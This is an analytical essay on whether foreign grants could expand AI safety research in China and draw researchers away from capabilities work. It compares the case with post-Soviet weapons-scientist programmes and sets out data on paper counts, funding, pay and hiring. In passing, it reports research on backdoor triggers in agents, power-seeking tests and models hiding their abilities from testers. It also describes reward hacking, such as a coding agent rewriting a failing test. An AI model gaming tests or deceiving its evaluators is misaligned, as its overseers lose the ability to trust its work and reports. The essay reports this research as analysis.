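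Staff at the American laboratories disagreed about whether younger scientists belonged in the programme. Senior officials at Livermore told GAO that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next, so age and experience should not rule anyone out. An official at Argonne National Laboratory thought it reasonable to question the inclusion of anyone born in the mid-1960s or later.

Ball and Gerber's survey gives the Livermore officials some support, because older scientists were less willing to consider working in the four countries. Another paper based on the survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, reports that younger scientists were more likely to see their responsibilities in individualistic terms than in social ones. Younger scientists might therefore be more willing to leave, but they would have less weapons knowledge to take with them.

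The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations. It rejected the one to reassess whether it still needed the programme, saying it had already done so and found that the work should continue. GAO answered that the Department's reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered its efforts with weapons scientists as a whole, and dated from when a second programme, since ended, was creating jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

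After a congressional hearing, the Department carried out a new review anyway. GAO later reported that the review led the Department to cancel two projects at an institute of possible concern and start phasing out more than 50 at institutes it considered less important. The Department's intelligence office also began checking the lists of participants. But the Energy Secretary told Congress in October 2008 that working with former weapons scientists still served American interests.

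GAO also doubted the figure of 2,790 jobs, because the Department relied on reports from companies and institutes without verifying them. One Russian institute had reported 350 jobs, but its officials told GAO that no more than 160 people there had worked on the commercial projects, mostly part time. Across the programme, 898 of the claimed jobs were part-time. The Department did not require people in these jobs to leave their weapons institutes, so some may have continued with research that could be used in weapons.

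By 2011 the Department no longer treated commercial results as a leading measure of success. Its only remaining performance measure was the share of costs that other funders paid, which did not track what the scientists were doing.

### How much depended on the collapse of state funding

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball's lecture at the Wilson Center. Weiner writes that staff at a leading nuclear weapons institute had gone five months without pay by October 1996. Their salaries, when paid, averaged about $30 a month, so a grant of a few hundred dollars could keep someone in research for another year.

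Pay and funding later improved. *From Crisis to Transition*, based on focus groups with Russian nuclear physicists, reports that state funding had stabilised and that scientists could earn a decent living from Russian and foreign grants. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said they paid salaries regularly, funding had increased, and their scientists were unlikely to leave for countries of concern. One Ukrainian institute had just spent $500,000 on renovations, including a marble foyer.

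A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. The State Department had already decided that some institutes no longer needed its help, based partly on whether they paid staff on time and could attract other funding. The Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 of those institutes.

Many institute officials liked the grants because they helped keep valuable staff who might otherwise have moved to the United States or Western Europe. This is a strange result for a programme meant to reduce a threat to the United States. A foreign safety grant might have a similar effect in China if it persuaded a talented researcher to stay at a laboratory in Beijing instead of taking a job in California.

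Ganguli's data also suggest that grants do less to change careers when people have other options. She compared Moscow, where more jobs outside research were available and scientists had more chances to get other funding, with the rest of the former Soviet Union.

| Effect of a $500 grant | Outside Moscow | In Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–1997 | 2.0 more | 1.7 more, less certain |
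| Chance of still publishing, 1994–1997 | Up 38 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Chance of still publishing, 1998–2002 | Up 62 points, less certain | No clear effect |
| Chance of emigrating, among those still publishing | No clear effect | Down 32 points |

The emigration figure for Moscow is hard to take literally, because only about 10 percent of the scientists who just missed the cut-off for the $500 grant and kept publishing, in Moscow and elsewhere, emigrated. The regional difference in who stayed in science fits Ganguli's expectations better. A scientist in a poor region who lost her salary might have had to give up research, and $500 could prevent that. A scientist in Moscow could look for another grant, or leave for a private job that paid so much more that the grant could not make up the difference.

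Grants seem to have increased the number of papers that Moscow scientists wrote, but they had no clear effect on who stayed in science. Similarly, an AI safety grant might help someone already interested in safety to produce more without drawing anyone out of capabilities work.

Ganguli argues that research grants bring high returns when funding is low relative to the number of trained scientists. Where research is better funded, studies often find that a grant makes little difference, because researchers who are turned down can find money elsewhere. An AI researcher with a secure, well-paid job is in a very different position from a physicist in the former Soviet Union in 1993, so the large effects of the Soros grants are a poor guide to how she would respond to one.

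None of these studies measured how much weapons research a grant prevented, let alone how much one would prevent in a country that could afford to keep its scientists working on weapons. Measuring this would have required records of how grantees divided their time before and after the money arrived, and whether colleagues took over the work they dropped. Those records would probably have been hard to get, since the Russian government would not even give the ISTC the grantees' résumés.

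## Who does and who pays for AI safety research in China today?

Universities and state-backed institutes do most of the AI safety research that China publishes, and their output is growing fast. Companies also do some but publish few test results. Independent groups have very little money. A foreign grant would therefore matter much more in some parts of the field than in others.

The best measure of the field comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation that published its latest survey in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models) in April 2026, up 58 percent from about 36 in June 2025.

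Growth this fast makes it harder to tell what a grant has added. If a foreign foundation had paid for ten of the April papers, at least 11 of the 21 extra papers would have been written without its money, and some of the ten it funded might have found other funding without it. The grant could then have added well under ten safety papers a month.

### How Concordia counts papers

Concordia explained its method in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), though the 2026 edition may use somewhat different rules. It collected papers and preprints, which are articles that researchers post online before formal review, if Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. The papers had to study large AI models or models built for scientific research. Concordia then sorted them by subject:

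- Alignment, which Concordia takes to include making AI systems' actions good for society.
- Robustness, or how well a model withstands attacks and other disturbances.
- Systemic safety, which covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in science.
- Monitoring, which includes testing for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Concordia left out safety research on smaller models so that it could be confident about what it included. Its count would exclude a doctoral student who studies a small model because she can't afford the computing time for a large one, so it may miss some of the people who most need a grant.

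The count can also include work done outside China. One of the key groups in 2024 belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, but its safety researchers were in the United States.

Concordia identified key groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among these last authors on three or more frontier safety papers within about a year.

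| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The number of key groups fell between the first two periods, while the number of papers more than doubled. Concordia had raised the bar for inclusion, dropping five groups, merging two and adding four. The later rise from 11 to 28 is harder to dismiss, but part of it could come from existing groups publishing enough to pass the three-paper mark.

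The last two paper counts each cover a single month, so conference deadlines may have skewed them, but the long rise is too large for deadlines to explain. It is less clear whether safety has become a larger share of Chinese AI research, because the number of capabilities papers may have grown just as quickly.

No reliable estimate seems to exist of how many people work on safety full time. A professor with ten doctoral students could lead a key group even if eight of them worked on something else. In 2023 the AI researcher Fu Jie said he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he lacked funds. If that was typical at the time, counting everyone who wrote a safety paper would have greatly overstated the labour in the field.

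### What the researchers study

Much of the research deals with dangers that would worry a foreign funder. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes test questions from Shanghai AI Lab that cover biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Researchers at Tianjin University built tests for power-seeking behavior in models. A group at Peking University and the messaging service WeChat studied how an attacker could plant hidden triggers in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

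Some of the work also reflects domestic priorities. Another Shanghai AI Lab test checks whether answers are harmful and whether they reflect Chinese values such as harmony. A foreign funder might be less willing to pay for the values testing than for the harm testing.

In Concordia's count of Chinese AI safety papers, alignment was the most common subject in 2024, and far fewer papers were about interpretability. Concordia notes that much interpretability research uses smaller models, which the count excludes, so the gap may not mean that Chinese funders neglected the subject. A foundation would have to look at the excluded papers before deciding that interpretability needed its money.

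Concordia AI now tests models itself. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding may be a better guide to what needs funding than paper counts, since a popular research subject can still produce few methods that developers use.

In eight of the 11 key groups in 2024, at least one leading safety researcher had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by a citation-based measure. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and out of date, and they mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects. Still, they suggest that China has skilled people who could do more safety research if they had the time and money.

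### State-backed institutes

The Chinese state pays for much of this research by funding the institutions that do it. In *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay, Nick Corvino writes that the country's largest AI safety institutions, none of which works mainly on safety, are either part of the government or backed by it.

Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated programme called Safety and Trustworthy AI, and its researchers co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. In 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. The lab also develops the InternLM family of language models, so its safety staff work alongside people doing capabilities research.

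The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has a similar mix of safety and capabilities work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* listed it among the Chinese bodies that could work with foreign AI safety institutes. But BAAI also trains models to make them more capable, including Emu3.5.

Fungibility would be a serious problem at either place, since a grant for safety salaries could free the laboratory's own money to train models such as InternLM. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for an additional team or for a study that the laboratory had declined to fund, but it would still need to see enough of the laboratory's budget to know that the laboratory would not have paid for the team anyway.

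Two other state bodies have more influence over what companies do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended working with it on testing models. TC260 is a committee in China's official standards system. According to ChinaTalk, its AI safety working group is arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the working group, also runs Shanghai AI Lab.

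A foreign grant could do little to enlarge that working group, because the group has few positions and the state decides who fills them. But a grant could pay a university to develop a test that the group might later adopt. Zhou's two jobs give research at his laboratory a fairly direct route into national standards, so one good study there could affect more models than several at a university without that connection.

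The state's total spending is hard to estimate because a professor's salary and a laboratory's computing bill can support several kinds of research at once. The Chinese phrase for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also means AI security, which includes protecting data and preventing model theft, so a budget for *anquan* could pay for work that Concordia would not count. In 2024 Concordia found that several industry associations had set up *anquan* projects that dealt mainly with data and the content of AI outputs.

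### What CnAISDA adds

China launched CnAISDA in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Other countries had already formed a network of AI safety institutes without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

CnAISDA is a "research network", according to the Chinese name given by the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk reports that it launched without its own budget or staff. Its researchers work for Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and other member institutions, which therefore pay them.

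A foreign funder could not route grants through CnAISDA the way Western governments did through the ISTC, and would have to fund one of its members or someone outside the association. CnAISDA might still help a funder find a suitable group or reassure officials that a project was acceptable.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says CnAISDA could grow into something important, but describes Chinese efforts against catastrophic risks from frontier AI as still at a very early stage. If the government gave the association its own researchers and computing power, a joint project with it would be more like one with a foreign safety institute. For now, an announcement that CnAISDA had joined a project would not show that anyone had spent more time on safety.

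### What companies pay for

Chinese AI companies employ some safety researchers. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was among the key groups in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included one of the team's papers in a list of the previous year's best safety research. The paper was about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a model after training. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department.

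The same issue of the newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by AI agents. Reward hacking is when a system scores well without doing the task properly, such as when a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes instead of fixing the program. DeepSeek already has a commercial reason to prevent this, since customers don't want an agent that cheats, so a foreign grant for the same work would probably add little.

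Companies publish much less about whether their models are dangerous. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results published by launch.

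SemiAnalysis counted a safety disclosure only if the developer published a specific result for a named model, such as how often it produced harmful answers or how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. General statements that a company had tested a model did not count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the developers may have tested some of them privately.

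The 3.6 percent figure probably makes current practice look worse than it is. It includes models from 2021 and 2022, when the field was much younger. It also counts 857 releases from nine companies, about 95 each, and many of those may have been minor versions of the same model. The report has no comparable figure for American developers.

More worryingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control. Small updates to old models can't explain that gap. China's AI Safety Governance Framework recognises that a model might deceive its testers or hide its abilities, but SemiAnalysis found that the framework sets no mandatory requirements based on what a model can do.

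A company that has already tested its model for safety can publish the results for very little, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The company may be holding back because bad results could embarrass it, or because its rivals publish nothing. A foundation could pay outside researchers to test a model that anyone can download, but they would need the company's permission to test one before release.

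Companies readily pay for the safety work that regulators require. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing requirements include a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The company also has to show that its model refuses forbidden questions without refusing too many ordinary ones, and testing this can involve a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

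By March 2026 there had been more than 6,000 filings, and businesses were selling help with them. Some advertised on Taobao, China's largest shopping website. A ChinaTalk writer contacted several sellers while posing as a student start-up and found their prices varied and seemed negotiable. More established firms sell testing as a regular service.

Much of this business has little to do with safety research as a foreign funder would understand it. A company has to make sure its chatbot does not describe Taiwan as independent or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Someone who prepares the lists of blocked terms used for this works in "AI safety" by the Chinese regulator's definition, but does not contribute to research on whether a model might escape human control.

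The filing system shows how quickly paid work appears when a company needs it to launch a product. If regulators required tests for biological misuse, companies would have to pay somebody to run them. A foreign grant could help develop those tests before regulators required them, when companies had little reason to buy them.

### Private and foreign money

China has enough private wealth to support a much larger field. Corvino cites a count of 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, and says one or two of them could finance a sizeable group of safety organisations. But he writes that independent AI safety in China has "basically no money".

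Part of the reason is that Chinese donors give less and give to other causes. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies supplied 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals supplied 67 percent of the American total. A single billionaire can fund research that almost nobody else thinks important, whereas a company's charitable budget usually has to satisfy more people. Chinese law also requires charities to work under Communist Party leadership, which encourages donors to choose causes the state already approves of.

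Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of the 2023 donations, or roughly $2 billion. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $20 million a year. The real amount is unknown because, as EconoTimes points out, the donation figures don't separate AI safety from other research. Corvino's claim therefore rests on his knowledge of the field rather than on a measured total. The shortage of independent organisations makes the claim believable but doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

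Western donors give much more to AI safety than Chinese donors do. Corvino estimates that Western AI safety philanthropy totals $250 million to $600 million a year, and he predicts that it will pass $1 billion in 2027 as money from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI reaches donors. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Corvino finds no Chinese equivalent.

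One percent of that money, by the current estimate, would be $2.5 million to $6 million a year. If each researcher in China cost $50,000 a year in salary and computing time, an illustrative figure, this would pay for 50 to 120 people. That could make a noticeable difference to a field with 28 key groups, though the sum would be tiny compared with the budget of a company training frontier models.

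Foreign money already pays for some safety research in the region through ordinary employment. Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, was one of the key safety research groups there in 2024. Its researchers worked with the University of Science and Technology of China on preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry. Microsoft already had a laboratory whose researchers wanted to do this work, so it did not need a special programme to recruit scientists from a rival state.

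It is unclear how much foreign grant money reaches Chinese safety researchers, since nobody has published even a total for independent groups' funding from all sources. A foreign fund that accepts applications from China would also need a lawful way to pay the successful applicants, and China restricts how foreign non-profits can operate there. A professor in Beijing might therefore be eligible for a grant but have difficulty receiving it.

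### Where a grant would make the most difference

Young researchers seem to have the clearest need. Corvino met ambitious people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but only a handful of positions existed outside a poorly funded doctoral track. A graduate who cared about AI risk was still expected to get a "real" job eventually. In China the field was "more of a hobby", while in San Francisco or London the same person could build a well-paid career in it.

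His account fits Fu Jie's from three years earlier, though the number of papers has grown several times since then. More papers do not necessarily mean more jobs. A professor can add a safety project to an existing group, and his student can publish two good papers, then leave for a company because nobody offers her a permanent post. A two-year grant might only delay her departure. Five years of funding, or a post that a Chinese university agreed to fund after the grant ended, would give her a better reason to stay.

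Corvino's evidence comes from people he met and off-the-record conversations, so it may overrepresent those who were already enthusiastic about safety. But they are also the people most likely to apply for a grant. Paying them could produce a good deal of safety research without drawing anyone out of a capabilities job. Whether people in those jobs would apply is a separate question.

Independent groups could also work on questions that neither companies nor the state yet consider important. Corvino remembers that in 2019 many ideas now common in AI safety still sounded like science fiction, but researchers in the West could pursue them by joining a small non-profit. He thinks this is harder in China because a system built around the state gives more weight to credentials and rank. A grant might therefore make more difference to a young researcher with an unusual idea than to a well-known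 professor whose university would support the next project anyway.

New places to do this work seem to be appearing. In July 2026 the American podcaster Nathan Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing during a two-week visit, which he describes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. A funder would want to know whether such a hub can pay researchers for several years or mainly gives people somewhere to meet. Foreign money could help if the hub lacks money for salaries, but if Chinese backers already cover them, the same grant might do more for a doctoral student who can't afford computing time.

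## Would a grant take researchers away from capabilities work?

A grant would probably increase safety research far more than it reduced capabilities work. It would reduce capabilities work only if it went to people who would otherwise be doing that work and their laboratories didn't replace them.

Suppose a foundation funds N researchers, and each moves a share t of her working time to the funded project. Of that time, a share c would otherwise have gone to capabilities work. Laboratories then make up a share r of what they lose, by hiring someone or by giving the tasks to colleagues. The rest is the net diversion:

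Net diversion = N × t × c × (1 − r)

Safety added depends on u, the share of the funded time that would have gone to safety work anyway:

Safety added = N × t × (1 − u)

For example, if 200 researchers each gave half their time, the programme would fund 100 researcher-years annually. Suppose that, without the grant, 30 of those would have gone to capabilities work, 50 to safety work and 20 to other things, such as teaching. The programme would then add 50 researcher-years of safety work, and laboratories would lose 30 researcher-years of capabilities work. If they replaced 80 percent of that loss, they would end up 6 short.

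The next table shows the researcher-years of capabilities work lost each year for different values of c and r, with the 200 researchers still at half time.

| Share of funded time taken from capabilities work (c) | 90% replaced | 80% replaced | 50% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 80% | 8 | 16 | 40 | 64 |

The programme would take a lot of research time away from capabilities work only if the foundation recruited mainly from capabilities laboratories and those laboratories struggled to find replacements. Recruiting there would also add more safety work. If 80 of every 100 funded researcher-years would otherwise have gone to capabilities work, at most 20 would have gone to safety work anyway, so the programme would add at least 80 researcher-years of safety work.

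When nearly all the researchers who leave capabilities work are replaced, a small error in the estimated replacement rate causes a large error in the expected diversion. A foundation that assumes a rate of 80 percent when the true rate is 95 percent will expect four times the diversion it gets.

The effect of losing 64 researcher-years depends on where they come from. Zijing Wu reports in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* that Moonshot, a Beijing company, built a model that competes with the world's best with a team of 300. Losing 64 of them would shrink the team by about a fifth, but the same loss spread across the industry would be hard to notice. The Taiwanese journalist 宋 reports in *陸企加價搶矽谷人才 美AI研究環境仍占優* that China already had a net loss of 1,729 AI researchers to other countries in 2025.

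### Whose time the grant buys

Half-time funding suits university researchers, who can usually run several projects at once. An engineer at ByteDance would probably have to resign before she could work for a foreign foundation. Among company staff, t is therefore likely to be close to 1 for those who accept a grant and 0 for everyone else.

The work may also change less than the grant agreement suggests. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with publications from large European Union and US health programmes. The programmes clearly changed which projects received money, but had a more moderate effect on what researchers published. An AI researcher could similarly describe a study of better reasoning as a study of reliability and carry on much as before.

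Nobody seems to have measured c for AI safety grants. The Soviet record suggests it could be low even when a funder tries to raise it, since more than half of the participants in GAO's 2007 audit claimed no weapons experience.

Some of the time a grant pays for could come from fundraising. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) modelled what researchers would do under a different allocation of research resources. With more guaranteed funding, the modelled researchers spent less time raising money, and total research time rose by about 25 percent. If a grant lets a Beijing professor stop writing applications for a few months, it can add safety research without taking time from capabilities work.

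The value of u varies just as much from person to person. It may be close to zero for a graduate who can't find a paid safety job, and close to one for an established professor. The foundation can learn something about u by asking applicants what they will do if it turns them down, although they have a reason to say they will abandon the work.

### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

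The best evidence on whether scientists will change subject for money comes from American health research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists often propose their own ideas to the NIH, but it also runs competitions that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

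Myers combined data on how much money each competition offered, how similar its subject was to each scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). He judged similarity by comparing the language of scientists' publications with that of the NIH's calls. If scientists pass over large sums for unfamiliar subjects and apply for smaller sums close to their own, their choices show how reluctant they are to change direction.

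Myers estimates from these choices that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change her research by 30 percent. This is much more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. In the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a small change would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Over a four-year grant, that also comes to $4 million.

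These are small changes of subject. In the paper's online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be unusually close to her previous work. Developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about an average distance from it. He estimates that she would need four times the funding to find the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue one.

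The $4 million is expected funding, which takes into account that most applicants lose. To someone who doesn't mind risk, a certain $4 million is worth as much as a one-in-five chance of $20 million. A foundation that made direct offers could therefore get the same response with smaller grants than a competition would need.

The similarity of researchers' work to a funding call influenced who applied much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. A foundation might therefore do best with capabilities researchers whose current work is already close to a safety problem.

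Myers also studied what scientists did after winning a grant. He compared people whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the subject the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A Chinese researcher who switched to safety for a grant might likewise go back to capabilities work when the grant ended.

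At $4 million each, 200 researchers would cost $800 million, more than Western donors give to AI safety in a year, even by the ChinaTalk essay's highest estimate. But the NIH figure could be far too high or too low for AI.

Switching topics may be easier in AI than in biomedicine because researchers can keep more of their tools. A biomedical researcher who switches may need new equipment, and a single piece routinely costs more than $100,000. An AI researcher can study how a model fails using the same chips and much of the same software as before. Someone who trains models to write better code could learn to train them to refuse dangerous requests without starting her career over.

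On the other hand, NIH applicants didn't have to resign from a company or give up shares. They were also mostly used to choosing their own research topics. And a grant pays for research, so $4 million from the NIH is worth much less to a scientist than $4 million in salary. An estimate for AI would have to separate the money a researcher needs for the project from the pay she wants for herself.

Making a grant larger or longer may do little to change what researchers do. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked US professors how they would respond to hypothetical grants. Professors offered larger grants were less likely to say they would pursue projects less related to their current work, but realistic changes in size or length shifted the answers by only one or two percentage points.

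Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what recipients do. Their hypothetical grants could pay for any research, so a grant restricted to safety might change behaviour more. Still, a foundation that wants to raise c should probably focus more on choosing whom to fund than on adjusting the grant's length.

### What Chinese laboratories pay

Pay at Chinese frontier laboratories has risen quickly. The following annual packages, which can include shares and bonuses, come from *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). The dollar figures assume about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

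| Position | Package | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest stars | 100 million yuan or more ($15 million) | A few in each model team |
| Well-known researchers | More than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 10 to 20 in each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($740,000) | Dozens in each company |
| Ordinary frontline researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan ($300,000 to $445,000) | The largest group |

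The article relies on recruiters and unnamed employees, and the highest pay figures are the least certain. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts pay packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan. In April 2026 a Chinese outlet claimed that Guo Daya, a researcher who left DeepSeek for ByteDance, could earn an average of 100 million yuan a year (Wang, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, 2026). A ByteDance executive denied this, saying that everyone who joined the company's model team received a standard mix of cash and share options (Yicai Global, 2026).

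Most AI jobs in China pay much less. Max Xiao, a recruiter quoted in Ginger River Review's *What China’s AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, says that packages of 3 million yuan for new PhDs are real but unusual, and that the great majority of people may still get 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($45,000 to $74,000) a year in cash. *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan* (Du, 2026) reports that a recruitment platform's survey found starting pay of 27,000 yuan a month for top algorithm roles, or about $48,000 a year.

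Figures from company accounts fall between these extremes. MiniMax spent about $203,000 per employee in 2025, and Z.ai spent at an annual rate of about $140,000 per employee in the first half of 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Các công ty AI Trung Quốc tìm cách 'săn đầu người'*. These averages cover all staff, so frontline researchers may well earn more.

A foundation can use the two formulas to calculate the cost of each result. If a full-time grant costs $300,000 a year, each researcher-year of safety work added costs $300,000 ÷ (1 − u), or $600,000 if u is 0.5. Each researcher-year of capabilities work lost costs $300,000 ÷ [c × (1 − r)], or $5 million with the illustrative values.

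Offering $50,000 would cut those costs to $100,000 and about $830,000 if the same people accepted. But few frontline researchers would take such a large pay cut, so the foundation would fund more academics instead. That would lower c and raise the cost of diversion again.

Frontier laboratories can also offer researchers a chance to build leading models. 宋 reports that three Chinese researchers in the United States said they would stay with American companies even if Chinese firms paid the same, partly because they wanted to work on the most advanced models. According to 华尔街见闻, many young researchers in China think that helping to train a leading model will do more for their careers than cash now.

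A foundation may be able to offer some people a permanent academic job, which a laboratory can't. One doctoral student in Shanghai was about to accept a start-up's offer when a competitor won him over by promising a university post. A safety grant that came with a permanent post might attract someone like him for much less than a star researcher would cost.

Company researchers who leave may lose share options as well as salary. ByteDance has offered its AI team special options to discourage departures, according to Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up*. If options vest over four years and a researcher resigns after two, she could lose half of them. A grant that matched only her salary would leave her worse off.

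### Who would take their places

China trains many potential replacements for researchers who leave capabilities work. Zou's *Universities cater to AI study demand* (2026) reports that more than 600 universities had launched AI undergraduate programmes by 2026, compared with 35 in 2018. MacroPolo's *How Realistic Are Chinese University AI Ambitions?* (2023) counts more than 2,300 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, including 350 at elite institutions. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI programme.

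The number of graduates each year matters more than the number of programmes, but it is harder to find out. If 600 universities each produced 50 AI graduates a year, China would gain 30,000 annually. Even if only one in a thousand could do the work of a frontier researcher, those 30 people could replace the 30 researcher-years that the illustrative programme takes from laboratories.

The supply of potential AI researchers is still growing. Southeast University planned 600 more undergraduate places for 2026, and several leading universities concentrated their new places in AI and other strategic fields, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026). Those students won't finish a four-year degree until about 2030, so they could not replace someone who left this year.

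Demand is also growing, and a degree in AI doesn't qualify most people to lead a large training run. China Money Network's *China's AI Talent Race* (2026) distinguishes the demand for exceptional researchers from the demand for graduates with basic AI skills. In the survey Du describes, more than half of the openings were for engineers who develop AI applications, and 56.8 percent of the companies recruiting AI staff on campuses wanted to hire more people than the year before.

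Chinese laboratories are more willing than American ones to hire beginners. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that six Chinese AI companies asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at leading US laboratories. Postings with no stated requirement counted as zero. Among those that named a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, still well below the American one. Nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles were for campus recruits.

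This suggests that laboratories could fill junior posts quickly, though job advertisements don't show how well new recruits perform. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to replace someone who leaves on a two-year grant, and the new person works at half speed for another six months. The laboratory loses nine months of work out of 24, so r is about 0.63. If the grant lasted five years, the laboratory would still lose nine months, but r would rise to 0.85. Longer grants give researchers a better chance to build a career in safety, but give laboratories longer to recover.

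According to an employee quoted by 华尔街见闻, ByteDance's model unit, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires away the other. ByteDance could therefore probably absorb losing a few researchers to grants. A smaller company might not be able to afford a second team.

ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team within a year, and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. We can learn little from these moves about what a foreign safety grant would do, because the people who went to Tencent continued to do capabilities work. Even if the departures slowed ByteDance down, China as a whole may have lost very little.

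To estimate how much a grant would reduce capabilities work, a foreign funder needs to trace the resulting vacancies through the whole industry. If a Beijing laboratory replaces a grantee with someone from Alibaba, Alibaba has to hire someone else. The chain may end with a graduate or someone returning from abroad. China then loses the difference between what its industry could do with the grantee and what it can do with the newcomer, plus any work lost while people changed jobs.

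If chips limit Chinese laboratories more than people do, which analysts dispute, losing a researcher would slow them even less.

### Recruiting a few senior people

Replacing the most experienced researchers may take years. A recruiter quoted by 华尔街见闻 says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. When ByteDance began recruiting core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names.

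These people know which data to mix, how large to make a model and which approaches have already failed. Colleagues can't learn all of this from papers, and one full experiment to rediscover it on a very large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing time. After Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, he quickly helped improve ByteDance's image and video models.

Chinese companies seem to believe losing such people hurts a company. An employee at one large company said it had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to recruit them all. If any refused, the company would encourage them to found start-ups and help them find investors, because their departure would weaken the competitor either way.

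Suppose a foundation recruited ten people from this group full time. If they would otherwise have worked only on capabilities, and laboratories could replace 30 percent of that work, the net diversion would be 7 researcher-years (10 × 1 × 1 × 0.7). That is slightly more than the 200-person programme diverts, and each of those years might be worth many years of a junior researcher's work.

Paying the ten senior researchers 10 million yuan each would cost about $15 million a year. Paying the 200 researchers for half their time, at the frontline rate of $300,000 a year, would cost $30 million. But the senior programme would add at most ten researcher-years of safety work, while the half-time programme would add 50. A foundation that wants to slow a rival would therefore fund different people from one that wants as much safety research as possible.

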